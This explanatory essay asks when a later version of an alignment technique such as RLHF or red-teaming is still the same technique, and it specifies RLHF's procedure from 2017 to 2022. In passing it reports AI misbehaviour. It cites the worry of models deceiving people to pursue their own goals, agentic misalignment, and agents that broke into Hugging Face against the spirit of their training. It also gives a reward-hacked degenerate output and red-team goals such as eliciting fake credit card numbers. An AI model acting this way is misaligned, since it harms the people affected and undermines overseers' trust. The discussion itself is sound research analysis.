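# Telling a Surviving Alignment Technique from a Successor That Kept Its Name

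## What it means to say that an alignment technique has survived

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. An alignment technique is a repeatable procedure for doing that, or for checking whether a system already behaves that way. Researchers developed the best-known techniques on systems far weaker than those of late 2026, so much of the field's debate is about which techniques will keep working as systems grow more capable. People on both sides cite how techniques have performed so far. A typical argument is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, has worked since 2017 and so will probably work on the next models.

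The first half of that sentence is a survival claim, the statement that a technique which worked on earlier AI systems still works on later ones. It sounds like one fact, but it contains three statements:

- People still use the name "RLHF".
- What they do under that name is what researchers did in 2017.
- That procedure still produces, on current systems, the result it produced then.

Anyone can quickly confirm the first statement by opening a recent technical report. The other two are harder to confirm, and the prediction about the next models depends entirely on them. If developers have rebuilt the procedure every couple of years, nobody has nine years of evidence about one technique. The evidence instead covers a lineage of versions, each developed from the one before, and the latest may have only a year of use behind it. Even if developers have changed nothing, the record could be misleading,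 because a procedure that worked on a program playing Atari games, as RLHF did in 2017, might do much less for a system that writes software all day.

### RLHF in outline

RLHF began as a way to train systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the example of a person panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One possible reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while another starts by acknowledging that the situation is stressful. Most people know at once which reply they would rather receive, but hardly anyone could write out the rule that makes it better. A judgement that one of two behaviours or answers is better is called a preference comparison.

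OpenAI established the standard recipe for language models with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it on example answers until it replies to questions instead of extending them. Next, they collect comparisons showing which of two answers is preferred and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the first model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

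The model in training is the policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many rounds of trial and error it settles on a policy like "on below 70, off otherwise". In RLHF, the policy is the language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. Unlike the thermostat's reward, which is based on a measured temperature, the reward in RLHF is a reward model's estimate of what people would prefer, and that estimate can be wrong.

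Developers now use RLHF as one component of post-training, which means all training of a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. In everyday use, as Lambert notes, "RLHF" now covers several overlapping approaches, and some closely related methods learn directly from comparisons without a reward model. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), credits RLHF with a key part in training early AI assistants. In the current practice Pachocki describes, another AI usually judges a model's actions by checking them against a preference model or a written statement of how the model should behave. Whether this is still the 2017 technique depends on which changes count, and people can reasonably choose different criteria.

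### Red-teaming in outline

Red-teaming means finding a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term's popularity in the United States to Cold War military simulations, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Security professionals later adopted the term. Their red teams try to get into a building or a computer network while blue teams defend it. AI developers took the word from cybersecurity. In 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to red-team eight language models. They tried, for instance, to get a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number.

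They did this by typing prompts, without breaking into anything. Some experts CSET cites consider this closer to stress-testing software than to what a network red team does. Other AI red teams do work much closer to the older sense of the term. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes emulating real-world attacks on complete systems, which include much more than the model.

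Practitioners disagree about what "red-teaming" covers. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at contract red-teaming firms described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while several other participants stressed finding harmful content before it causes trouble. Participants in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) who came from reinforcement learning treated red-teaming as a search through a huge space of possible inputs, while people from security and language processing brought other assumptions and methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes current AI practice for a "critical disconnect" from the best practices of cybersecurity. So a company that says it has red-teamed its models for years tells outsiders little unless it also reports what the testers did.

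### What a technique guards against, and how anyone knows it worked

A threat model is a description of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and by what means. At DEF CON the threat was roughly a member of the public who talks a chatbot into misbehaving. A thief who copies the model is a different threat, and typing prompts into a chat window does not test the defences against theft. The model itself can also be the threat. In the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described the worry that heavy reinforcement learning could produce a model that pursues its own goals and deceives people along the way.

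A measure is the quantity someone cites as evidence that a technique has worked, such as a game score, a win rate between two models' answers, or a failure rate. Automated auditing was the best measure of alignment Leike knew of, though Leike also called it "very imperfect". In automated auditing, one AI system puts the model under test into a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to elicit bad behaviour. A separate AI then judges the transcript.

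Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, which depends on what they count. Say a tester has ten harmful goals and tries ten prompts for each. Five of the hundred prompts work, each on a different goal. The attack success rate is 5% if the tester counts attempts and 50% if the tester counts goals. Anyone comparing a rate from 2022 with one from 2026 has to know whether each tester counted attempts or goals.

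### Same name, same procedure

Two questions sort any pair of techniques: do they share a name, and do they share a procedure?

| | Same procedure | Different procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Same name** | OpenAI trained InstructGPT and then ChatGPT with RLHF, with slight differences in data collection. | Network red-teamers break into computers; red-teamers at DEF CON typed prompts to chatbots. |
| **Different name** | Researchers first called RLHF "reinforcement learning from human preferences" as well. | RLHF rewards answers that people prefer; reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards answers that pass a check. |

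The ChatGPT example, including the word "slight", comes from OpenAI's announcement, which Lambert quotes. The method in the bottom right cell got its name in 2024, when Lambert and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, a set of open models. It suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer without relying on anyone's preferences.

Mistakes are likely only in the top right and bottom left cells. A reader who assumes that one name means one procedure will count a successor with the same name as survival, even though it differs in the parts that matter from the technique that first had the name. This makes the record look longer than it is. The opposite mistake is to count an old technique as a replacement because it has a new name. A reader who took "reinforcement learning from human preferences" for an abandoned forerunner of RLHF would conclude that researchers had dropped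 their method, when they had only settled on another name for it.

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, and they call the first error the jingle fallacy and the second the jangle fallacy. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives examples from personality research. Two scales are both labelled "orderliness", but researchers use one to ask people whether they do unexpected things and the other to ask whether they can never find anything. "Grit" and "conscientiousness" sound like separate traits, but researchers have measured both with the statement "I finish whatever I begin".

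Psychologists have known of the two errors for more than a century. Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*, argues that recent concern has gone mostly to the jangle error, partly because standard statistics can detect when two scales with different names get nearly the same answers from the same people. Those methods have much more trouble detecting when one label covers different things. This also happens in machine learning. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), criticized fairness researchers for borrowing the term "disparate impact" from a complex legal doctrine and applying it to simple equations.

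For alignment, the jingle error seems more dangerous than the jangle error because it creates unwarranted confidence. The jangle error wastes evidence but errs towards caution. The jingle error also causes practical problems. CSET warned regulators that a legal requirement to red-team would be wide open to interpretation without a shared definition. One company could satisfy it with a month of attempted break-ins and another with an afternoon of offensive prompts.

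### Why the difference matters

Much of the hope for aligning stronger systems rests on working step by step. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set out an iterative programme in which researchers try to align capable systems and study how their techniques scale and where they break. According to OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment*, if AI progress comes as a series of increasingly useful systems, with no sudden jump, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This plan needs methods that carry over, so that developers can keep most of what worked on one model and spend their effort on the rest. If little carries over, they start almost from scratch each time, on a more capable system.

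No one can yet use theory to determine which of these is the case. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, or how a model will act in situations unlike those in its training, and he does not expect one soon without help from more powerful AI. The main evidence people cite is therefore experience with past techniques.

Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's models became steadily more aligned between May and November 2025, as measured by automated auditing. One problem, agentic misalignment (harmful behaviour by models that act on their own), fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Anthropic's staff made new training and reward-modelling data aimed at that problem, so the result is good evidence that a capable team could fix a fault in the models of 2025. It is much weaker evidence that any one technique had lasted,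 and Leike expects that many current approaches will no longer work in the same way once people can't follow what the models are doing.

Training can also carry over only in part. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki writes that they kept to one boundary by not manipulating people to get access, but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Whether the training "still worked" therefore depends on which part of it is meant and what it is applied to. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. People disagree about how much past success predicts, but they can hardly debate this until they agree on which procedure succeeded.

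### The steps of the check

A survival claim can fail at several points, so it helps to take them in order:

1. Choose what counts as the same technique, before looking at the history.
2. Write a specification for each date: the technique's inputs, steps, objective, judge and kind of system.
3. Compare the specifications, and judge each change by the criterion from step 1.
4. Find which part of the technique produced the result.
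5. Check whether the threat model or the measure changed between the dates.
6. Run a fixed-technique test, which applies an unchanged specification to a newer or larger model.
7. Decide how much the verdict says about systems that do not exist yet.

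## Choosing what counts as the same technique

Anyone comparing the RLHF of 2017 with the RLHF of 2026 first needs a rule for deciding when two versions are the same technique. Computer scientists have looked for such a rule for algorithms, which are much simpler and better defined than alignment techniques, but have not agreed on one. Their reasons for disagreeing also apply to RLHF and red-teaming.

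### When two algorithms are the same

An algorithm is a procedure for working something out, such as long division, and a program is one way of writing it for a computer. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky (2010) imagines a professor who teaches an algorithm and sends the class home to program it. Students who don't copy each other will return many different programs that all implement the same algorithm. It is therefore natural to treat an algorithm as a group of programs that are "essentially" the same.

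Defining "the same technique" precisely requires an equivalence relation, which sorts every program into exactly one group. The relation has to meet three conditions. Every program is the same as itself. If A is the same as B, then B is the same as A. If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that no equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". They consider only algorithms that proceed one small step at a time, with no outside input along the way. This restriction strengthens their case, because a relation that worked for all algorithms would also have to work for these.

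Competent people disagree about whether two versions of a procedure are the same algorithm. Euclid's algorithm, for example, finds the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 100 and 15, the remainders are 10, 5 and 0, so the answer is 5. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For 100 and 15, it reaches the same answer after eight subtractions instead of three divisions.

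We have good reasons to call the subtraction and division versions different algorithms, since the subtraction version is slower and a child who can subtract but not divide can carry it out. Yet most mathematicians would call either one "the Euclidean algorithm", and when asked what that is, they usually describe the division version, which Euclid did not write. People also use the name for a variant that replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 15 nearest to 100 is 105, so the calculation goes straight to 5 without passing through 10.

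The people judging whether two techniques are the same sometimes benefit from a particular answer. Blass and colleagues remark that if X invents an algorithm and Y later modifies it, X is more likely than Y to say that the two are the same. Similarly, an alignment researcher who introduced a technique benefits if every later success is credited to it, while one with a new variant benefits if it counts as new. These incentives can affect what even honest researchers say.

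Blass and colleagues think a person's purpose matters even more than these differences of opinion, because it can lead the same person to different answers on different occasions. Suppose one program turns an input into a long intermediate text, and a second program turns that text into the answer. Each takes time in proportion to the length of its input and needs very little memory. There are two ways to join them:

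- Run the first program to the end, store the whole intermediate text, then start the second. This is still fast, but it needs enough memory for the whole text.
- Start the second program at once. Whenever it needs a character of the text, run the first program again to produce that one character, then forget it. This needs hardly any memory, but an input ten times as long can take a hundred times as long to process.

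Someone with a short input and a large computer can treat two versions of an algorithm as the same, because the choice between them is an implementation detail. Someone working under a strict limit on time or memory has to treat them as different. A mathematician who uses the algorithm in a proof may care only about the idea behind it.

The last argument is about small changes that add up. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one element, the pivot, moving smaller elements to one side and larger ones to the other, and then doing the same with each side. The pivot can be the first element, a random one, or the middle value of three elements. Few people would say that using five elements instead of three, or seven instead of five, makes a new algorithm. But if the number keeps growing, it eventually covers the whole list. By then, according to Blass and colleagues, finding the first pivot is practically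 as hard as sorting the list, and people are much less likely to regard the result as quicksort.

Blass alphabetises exam papers by sorting small stacks by eye and then merging them in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all, and both are standard algorithms. Increasing the stack size gradually turns the first into the second, again in steps so small that no single step seems to change the algorithm.

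Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Removing a single grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, even though removing enough of them eventually doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives the usual name for the cause, "tolerance": a vague word that applies to one thing also seems to apply to anything only slightly different. If "the same algorithm" is tolerant, it breaks transitivity, the third condition on an equivalence relation.

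These arguments from examples do not amount to a proof, and some researchers still look for a definition. Yanofsky proposes one, though he concedes that the decision is "really a subjective" one and that different relations can serve different purposes. Middelburg, in *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm* (2024), defines two relations as outer limits and a third between them that is "likely" appropriate. The philosopher Walter Dean is more doubtful, and argues in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science* (2016) that the ways computer scientists talk about algorithms leave the choice of relation largely open.

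Anyone can therefore define "the same algorithm" precisely, but no single definition seems to fit every use of the phrase. Such a definition is even less likely for alignment techniques than for methods of sorting a list. RLHF, for example, includes the people who compare answers, the instructions they follow and the model in training, as well as code.

### A technique that changes a little every year

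The problem of small changes matters most for claims that a technique has survived, because developers tend to revise techniques one part at a time. If a technique has nine parts and developers replace one original part each year, each version shares eight parts with the version before it, but after nine years no original part is left.

Requiring a minimum number of shared parts can give inconsistent answers about which versions are the same technique. Suppose the minimum is five. The original shares eight parts with the year-one version, which shares five with the year-five version, so each of these pairs counts as the same technique. But the original and the year-five version share only four parts, so they count as different techniques.

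Every threshold from one shared part to eight fails in this way. A rule that requires all nine parts to match is consistent, but any change then produces a new technique. A rule that requires no shared parts is also consistent, but it counts all techniques as the same.

Anyone checking a survival claim should compare the first version with the last. If a technique has nine parts and one is replaced each year, nine annual reports of "basically unchanged since last year" could all be fair, even though the first and last versions share no parts. The reports would also exaggerate the evidence for the current version. When the ninth replacement goes in, the oldest part has been in use for eight years, the newest is untried, and the average is four years, but the nine parts have never been used together.

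Counting parts also treats them all as equally important, but one part may produce nearly all of the technique's results. If developers replace that part in the first year, the technique that worked may be gone even though eight of its nine parts remain. If they leave it until the ninth year, what made the technique work will have lasted while they replaced the other eight parts.

Another option is to measure how far apart two versions are instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, does this for programs. Roughly, the distance between two programs depends on how complicated a rule is needed to rewrite one as the other, where the rule may never change what any program computes. But the two ends of a chain of programs are never further apart than the largest single step between them, so a measure of this kind would miss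 the gradual drift of the nine-part technique. Doubrovinski also proves that, for functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no computer program can estimate this distance even roughly. Even if people could calculate a distance, they would still have to decide how large it must be for two versions to count as different techniques.

### Same steps

The strictest test of whether two versions are the same technique is whether people carried out the same steps in both. Anyone with good documentation can check this without a theory of why the technique worked, and it leaves little room for argument about whether something changed.

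Scientists face a similar choice when they decide whether one study replicates another. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) call the common definition of replication, repeating a study's procedure, "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". They count a study as a replication if any result it could have would be evidence for or against the earlier claim. They still recommend sticking closely to the original procedure when theory is weak, because nobody then knows which changes are harmless. Theory is weak in alignment research too. Pachocki, as noted earlier, thinks the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise.

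The same steps can produce different results when applied to different systems. The physiologist Otto Loewi won a Nobel Prize for work that included an experiment on frogs, which suggested that nerves act on the heart by releasing a chemical. Others later failed to repeat the result, and so did Loewi. He had first used winter frogs, and the effect is much harder to demonstrate in summer because the frog heart's sensitivity to the chemical varies with the season. A list of steps that didn't specify the season would have left out something essential. Alignment techniques are applied to models, so a technique's specification has to include the kind of model.

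Whether two techniques count as the same also depends on the level of detail used to describe them. Blass and colleagues give the example of Euclid's algorithm on a very simple machine that stores numbers as tally marks. The most natural way to divide on that machine is to subtract repeatedly, so the division and subtraction versions become the same program. Descriptions of alignment techniques more often have the opposite problem of being so general that they hide real changes. "Collect feedback and train on it" fits almost anything called RLHF, though a description as specific as "use this learning rate with these forty people" would make every training run a separate technique. Anyone comparing a technique at two dates should describe it at the same level of detail for both.

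### Same objective

At the other extreme, two versions could count as the same technique if they have the same purpose. Most users think about tools this way because they care about what a tool does for them. This criterion also keeps trivial changes from counting as replacements. Under it, direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, counts as RLHF with different steps.

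Yanofsky places the view that only input and output count at one end of a range, and the view that every program is its own algorithm at the other. If only input and output count, all correct methods of sorting a list, including quicksort and mergesort, are one algorithm. Similarly, defining an alignment technique by an objective as broad as "make the model behave as intended" would make every training method that anyone has tried the same technique.

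A more serious problem for claims about future systems is that two methods with the same objective can scale very differently. Doubrovinski gives the example of two programs that find the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. One uses an efficient method, and the other checks every possible arrangement. They always give the same answer if they finish. If any two points can be linked directly, a network of five points has only 125 arrangements to check, but a network of a hundred points has about 10<sup>196</sup>, too many for any computer. Someone who had seen only small networks and judged by the objective would have no warning that one of the programs was about to become useless, and survival claims are mostly about this kind of growth.

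### Same reason for working

Health researchers faced a similar problem when they tested programmes across many towns or clinics. The standard advice was to keep a programme as similar as possible everywhere, so that a trial tested one thing. Hawe, Shiell and Riley (2004), in *Complex interventions*, suggested that this uniformity might be one reason some large community programmes had weak effects. They proposed standardising the function of each part and letting its form vary.

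Their example is a set of workshops for family doctors. A trial that standardises the form runs the same workshop in every town. Hawe and colleagues would first ask what the workshops are for. If the purpose were, say, to train doctors in a particular skill, each town could provide that training in whatever way suited its doctors, and the programme would still count as the same.

They support this with an analysis of 500 patient education trials. Programmes were more likely to work if they met certain criteria from theories of behaviour change, such as fitting the patient's learning needs or giving feedback on progress. These criteria describe what the parts of a programme do, not the form those parts take, such as a video. This is decent evidence that function helps predict success, but weaker evidence that changing the form is harmless. Testing that would require comparing different forms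 with the same function.

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a large research funder in the United States, made this idea official policy in standards it adopted in 2018. *Improving Comparative Effectiveness Research of Complex Health Interventions* (Esmail, Barasky and colleagues, 2020) explains the standards using the example of cognitive behavioural therapy, a psychological treatment. One of the therapy's core functions is to train patients in problem-solving and coping skills. Its form includes the number of sessions, the therapist's qualifications and whether patients attend in person or online. A therapist who moves the sessions online is still giving the same treatment, as long as patients still learn the skills.

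For alignment, this criterion is arguably the best basis for a forecast. If a later version keeps the feature that made a technique work, there is some reason to expect that version to work too. Under this criterion, developers can also change everything else without starting a new record.

Judging sameness by function requires knowing why the technique worked. Researchers can run experiments to find the part responsible, but in many cases nobody has, and the available explanation is only plausible. People can also describe a function so loosely that anything qualifies. If the function of therapy is "to help patients feel better", then a holiday counts as therapy. Hawe and colleagues warned that talk of complex systems must not become an excuse for "anything goes". The funder's standards try to prevent this by requiring researchers to state in advance how each function is supposed to lead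 to the result, with supporting theory or evidence, and which changes of form they will allow. Researchers must also record any unplanned changes.

### Same lineage

The remaining option is to count two versions as the same if one developed from the other. Papers usually cite what they build on, so lineage is often easy to trace. Lineage is the right criterion for writing a history or giving credit. A long lineage is also evidence that researchers can keep repairing their methods, as is Anthropic's fix for agentic misalignment.

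Lineage is much weaker evidence about a technique's procedure. In the nine-part example, the lineage is unbroken, but the last version has nothing in common with the first. Lineages also branch. If two groups change different parts of the same method, both results descend from the original, and each group can fairly call its version the continuation. The two versions may have little in common, and one may work where the other fails.

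The table applies all four criteria to cases from this section.

| Pair | Same steps | Same objective | Same reason for working | Same lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's algorithm by subtraction and by division | No | Yes | Yes: each step preserves the common divisors | Yes |
| Efficient and exhaustive search for the cheapest network | No | Yes | No | No |
| Therapy in person and online | No | Yes | Yes, if patients learn the same skills | Yes |
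| First and last versions of the nine-part technique | No | Depends on what the new parts are for | Depends on what produced the result | Yes |

### Fixing the purpose before looking

If what counts as the same technique depends on the purpose, it may seem that anyone can get the answer they like by choosing a criterion that is reasonable for some purpose. A company that wants to reassure the public can judge by lineage and say that its safety method has worked for nine years. A critic can judge by steps, point to last month's change in the training data, and say that the method has no record.

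One can fairly object to choosing a criterion after seeing the technique's history. Nosek and Errington describe the same abuse in science. People who wait for a study's result before deciding whether it was a replication can dismiss failures as "not really replications" and accept successes as confirmation. Someone who wants to discredit the original claim can dismiss the successes and accept the failures.

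People comparing techniques should first decide the purpose of the comparison, then use it to choose what counts as the same technique. Someone who wants to reproduce an old result needs the same steps. A customer choosing between products may need only the same objective, while a historian can rely on evidence that one technique developed from the other. None of them should switch criteria because they dislike the answer. People can still argue openly about which purpose matters, before they know which side it will help.

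With RLHF, though, everyone already knows much of the history, so nobody can commit to a criterion before knowing any of the results. Nosek and Errington acknowledge this difficulty for studies with known results. Their definition of replication suggests a partial check, which is to imagine the opposite outcome. Suppose a developer cites the good behaviour of its newest model as further proof that RLHF works. That behaviour supports the claim only if the developer would have counted bad behaviour against RLHF, rather than explaining that the training had changed too much for a fair comparison.

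Most claims that an alignment technique has survived are meant to support a forecast. To do so, the versions must share whatever explained the earlier success, and people must be able to expect that feature to hold next time. The exhaustive search, for example, succeeded on small networks because there were few arrangements to check. An exact copy of the program shares everything with the original, but the reason for the earlier success no longer applies on a large network.

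RLHF could face the same problem. Suppose it worked on the language models of 2022 because people could usually tell which of two answers was better. A version that replaced those people with a judge that couldn't tell would lack what explained the success, even if it kept every other part. A version that kept them would pass this half of the test, but it would still do little to help us predict what happens with models whose work is too difficult for people to judge.

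When nobody knows why a technique worked, it is safer to call a later version the same technique only if it uses the same steps. Any change to the steps then counts as a possible break in the record until someone has evidence that it made no difference. This rule will sometimes understate how long a technique has lasted, but like the jangle error, it errs on the side of caution.

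## Writing down what RLHF consisted of from 2017 to 2022

Four papers, from 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022, cover the main route from the first version of RLHF to InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with slight changes. Paul Christiano is an author of all four, so the lineage is not in dispute. Checking whether the procedure stayed the same requires a specification for each date, drawn from the methods sections because the abstracts are too general.

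### The procedure of 2017

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for assigning reward. Atari games have one, the score, but nobody has one for scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks like this, where people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it and perhaps can't demonstrate it. They tested the method mainly on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. These tasks had scores, which the team hid during training, blacking them out on the Atari screens, and used afterwards to check the results.

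Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy, a neural network that began by acting at random, played the game or moved the robot. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. Software picked pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sent them to a person, who chose the better clip.
3. A reward predictor, which later papers call a reward model, learned to predict the person's choices. Its output was the predicted reward in the first process.

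The processes ran at the same time, so as the policy improved, people compared clips of its newer behaviour and the reward predictor learned from those comparisons too. The team found that collecting every comparison at the start worked worse.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. They could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or press "can't tell", and the team then discarded the pair. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For the Atari games, they had to play for five minutes before judging any clips.

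The specification should also include the contractors' instructions, rather than listing the judge only as "a human". For a four-legged robot called Ant, the team asked people to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. Human feedback worked better on Ant than artificial feedback calculated from the true reward, apparently because of that instruction.

The reward predictor gives a number for each step of play, and a clip's score is the sum of those numbers. An Atari clip has 25 steps. If clips A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is:

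P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, e<sup>2</sup> is about 7.39 and e<sup>1</sup> about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives an estimate of who will win.

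Training changes the predictor so that it assigns a higher probability to the choices people actually made. The correction is small if the person picks A, which had a predicted chance of 73%, and larger if they pick B, which had 27%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used three reward predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their outputs. To choose which clips to show people, the software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the three predictions differed most.

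For the simulated robots, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system improved substantially on most of them, but it never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The team also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no score existed, in less than an hour with 900 comparisons they made themselves.

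The evidence from real people is thinner than the number of tasks suggests. Each human-feedback curve for the games and robots comes from a single training run, while the paper's other curves are averages of three to five runs. The method was still cheap, as Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari experiment cost about $36 for five hours of judging at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

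### Starting from a language model

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their policy started as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to continue web text. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

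GPT-2 builds text from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network that picked tokens at random would almost never produce a sentence that people could judge, so training from scratch, as in 2017, was hardly an option. The reward model also started from GPT-2, because its scores had to reflect what the text meant.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) covered only summaries and used larger models in the style of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. The researchers first trained these models to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then applied reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, kept this order but aimed for a model that could handle almost any written request, so contractors wrote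 example answers for it to imitate.

By 2022, then, the recipe included demonstrations, although one of the original attractions of the method was that it could do without them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used three sets of prompts:

- About 13,000 prompts with example answers, for the imitation stage. Contractors wrote most of these prompts.
- About 33,000 prompts for which contractors ranked several of the models' answers, to train the reward model. Most came from OpenAI's customers.
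- About 31,000 customer prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, with no human labels at all.

Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so they provide less information than the same number of separate judgements.

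### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be unfamiliar text that the reward model scores far too highly. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on an automatic score for positive sentiment, without constraining how far the model could change, one output began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

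To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have given it. If training has made an answer much more likely, the ratio of π to ρ is large and so is the penalty. β sets the penalty's weight. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers usually call the penalty the KL penalty.

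Suppose training has made answer A a thousand times more likely than it was in the original model, and the reward model scores it 3. Answer B scores 2.5 but is only twice as likely as before. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for news summaries. The KL penalty then takes 0.69 from A, leaving 2.31, and 0.07 from B, leaving 2.43, so training favours B. For Reddit posts they set β to 0.03, which would leave A with 2.79 and B with 2.48, so training would favour A. A specification that mentions "a KL penalty" without giving β therefore doesn't determine which answers training favours.

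In the style tasks, the penalty also helped define the goal. People judged only whether a passage was cheerful or descriptive, and the team relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

The 2017 method had no term to keep the policy close to its starting behaviour, which would have had little point because that behaviour was close to random. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from work by Natasha Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue, so this part of RLHF does not come from the 2017 paper.

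The penalty itself changed a little afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues measured drift from the model that had already learned to imitate human summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues likewise used the model from their imitation stage. The InstructGPT paper also added another term:

objective = average of { r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y|x)] } + γ × average of log π(z)

The first average is over prompts and the policy's answers to them, and π<sub>0</sub> is the model from the imitation stage. In the second average, *z* is text of the kind GPT-3 was pretrained on, so the term rewards the policy for continuing to predict such text well. OpenAI added it because training on preferences alone had made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. The paper also reports a version with γ set to zero. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the version with the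 extra term unless otherwise stated, and a specification has to record which version produced the result.

### Judging whole answers

In an Atari game, each action changes the situation in which the policy acts next. For example, moving the paddle left may return the ball or lose it. The 2017 reward predictor scored every step, although people compared only clips.

When a model writes a summary, it produces one token after another, but no outside world responds in between. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the reward model scores only the finished summary. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment", after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The policy receives a prompt, gives one answer, gets one score and moves on to an unrelated prompt. The software still treats each token as a step and applies the drift penalty token by token, but people judge the answer as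 a whole, and the reward model scores it as a whole.

This makes learning simpler in one respect, because the policy doesn't have to plan around the consequences of its actions, but it makes judging harder. A person can see in two seconds whether a robot is moving to the right, but has to read a whole post to know whether a summary is any good. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four options at a time partly for this reason, so that they could read the prompt once and judge several answers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that the researchers who followed went back to pairs. InstructGPT's rankings then raised the number of answers again.

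The formula for predicting choices stayed much the same. Ziegler and colleagues, who offered four options, calculated the probability of a choice by dividing e to the power of that answer's score by the sum of the same quantity for all four. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team used the Bradley–Terry formula of 2017, but replaced the sum over a clip with a single score for the whole answer. All three teams trained their policies against one reward model instead of the three predictors used in 2017, and dropped the search for pairs on which the predictors disagreed.

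### From continuous feedback to batches

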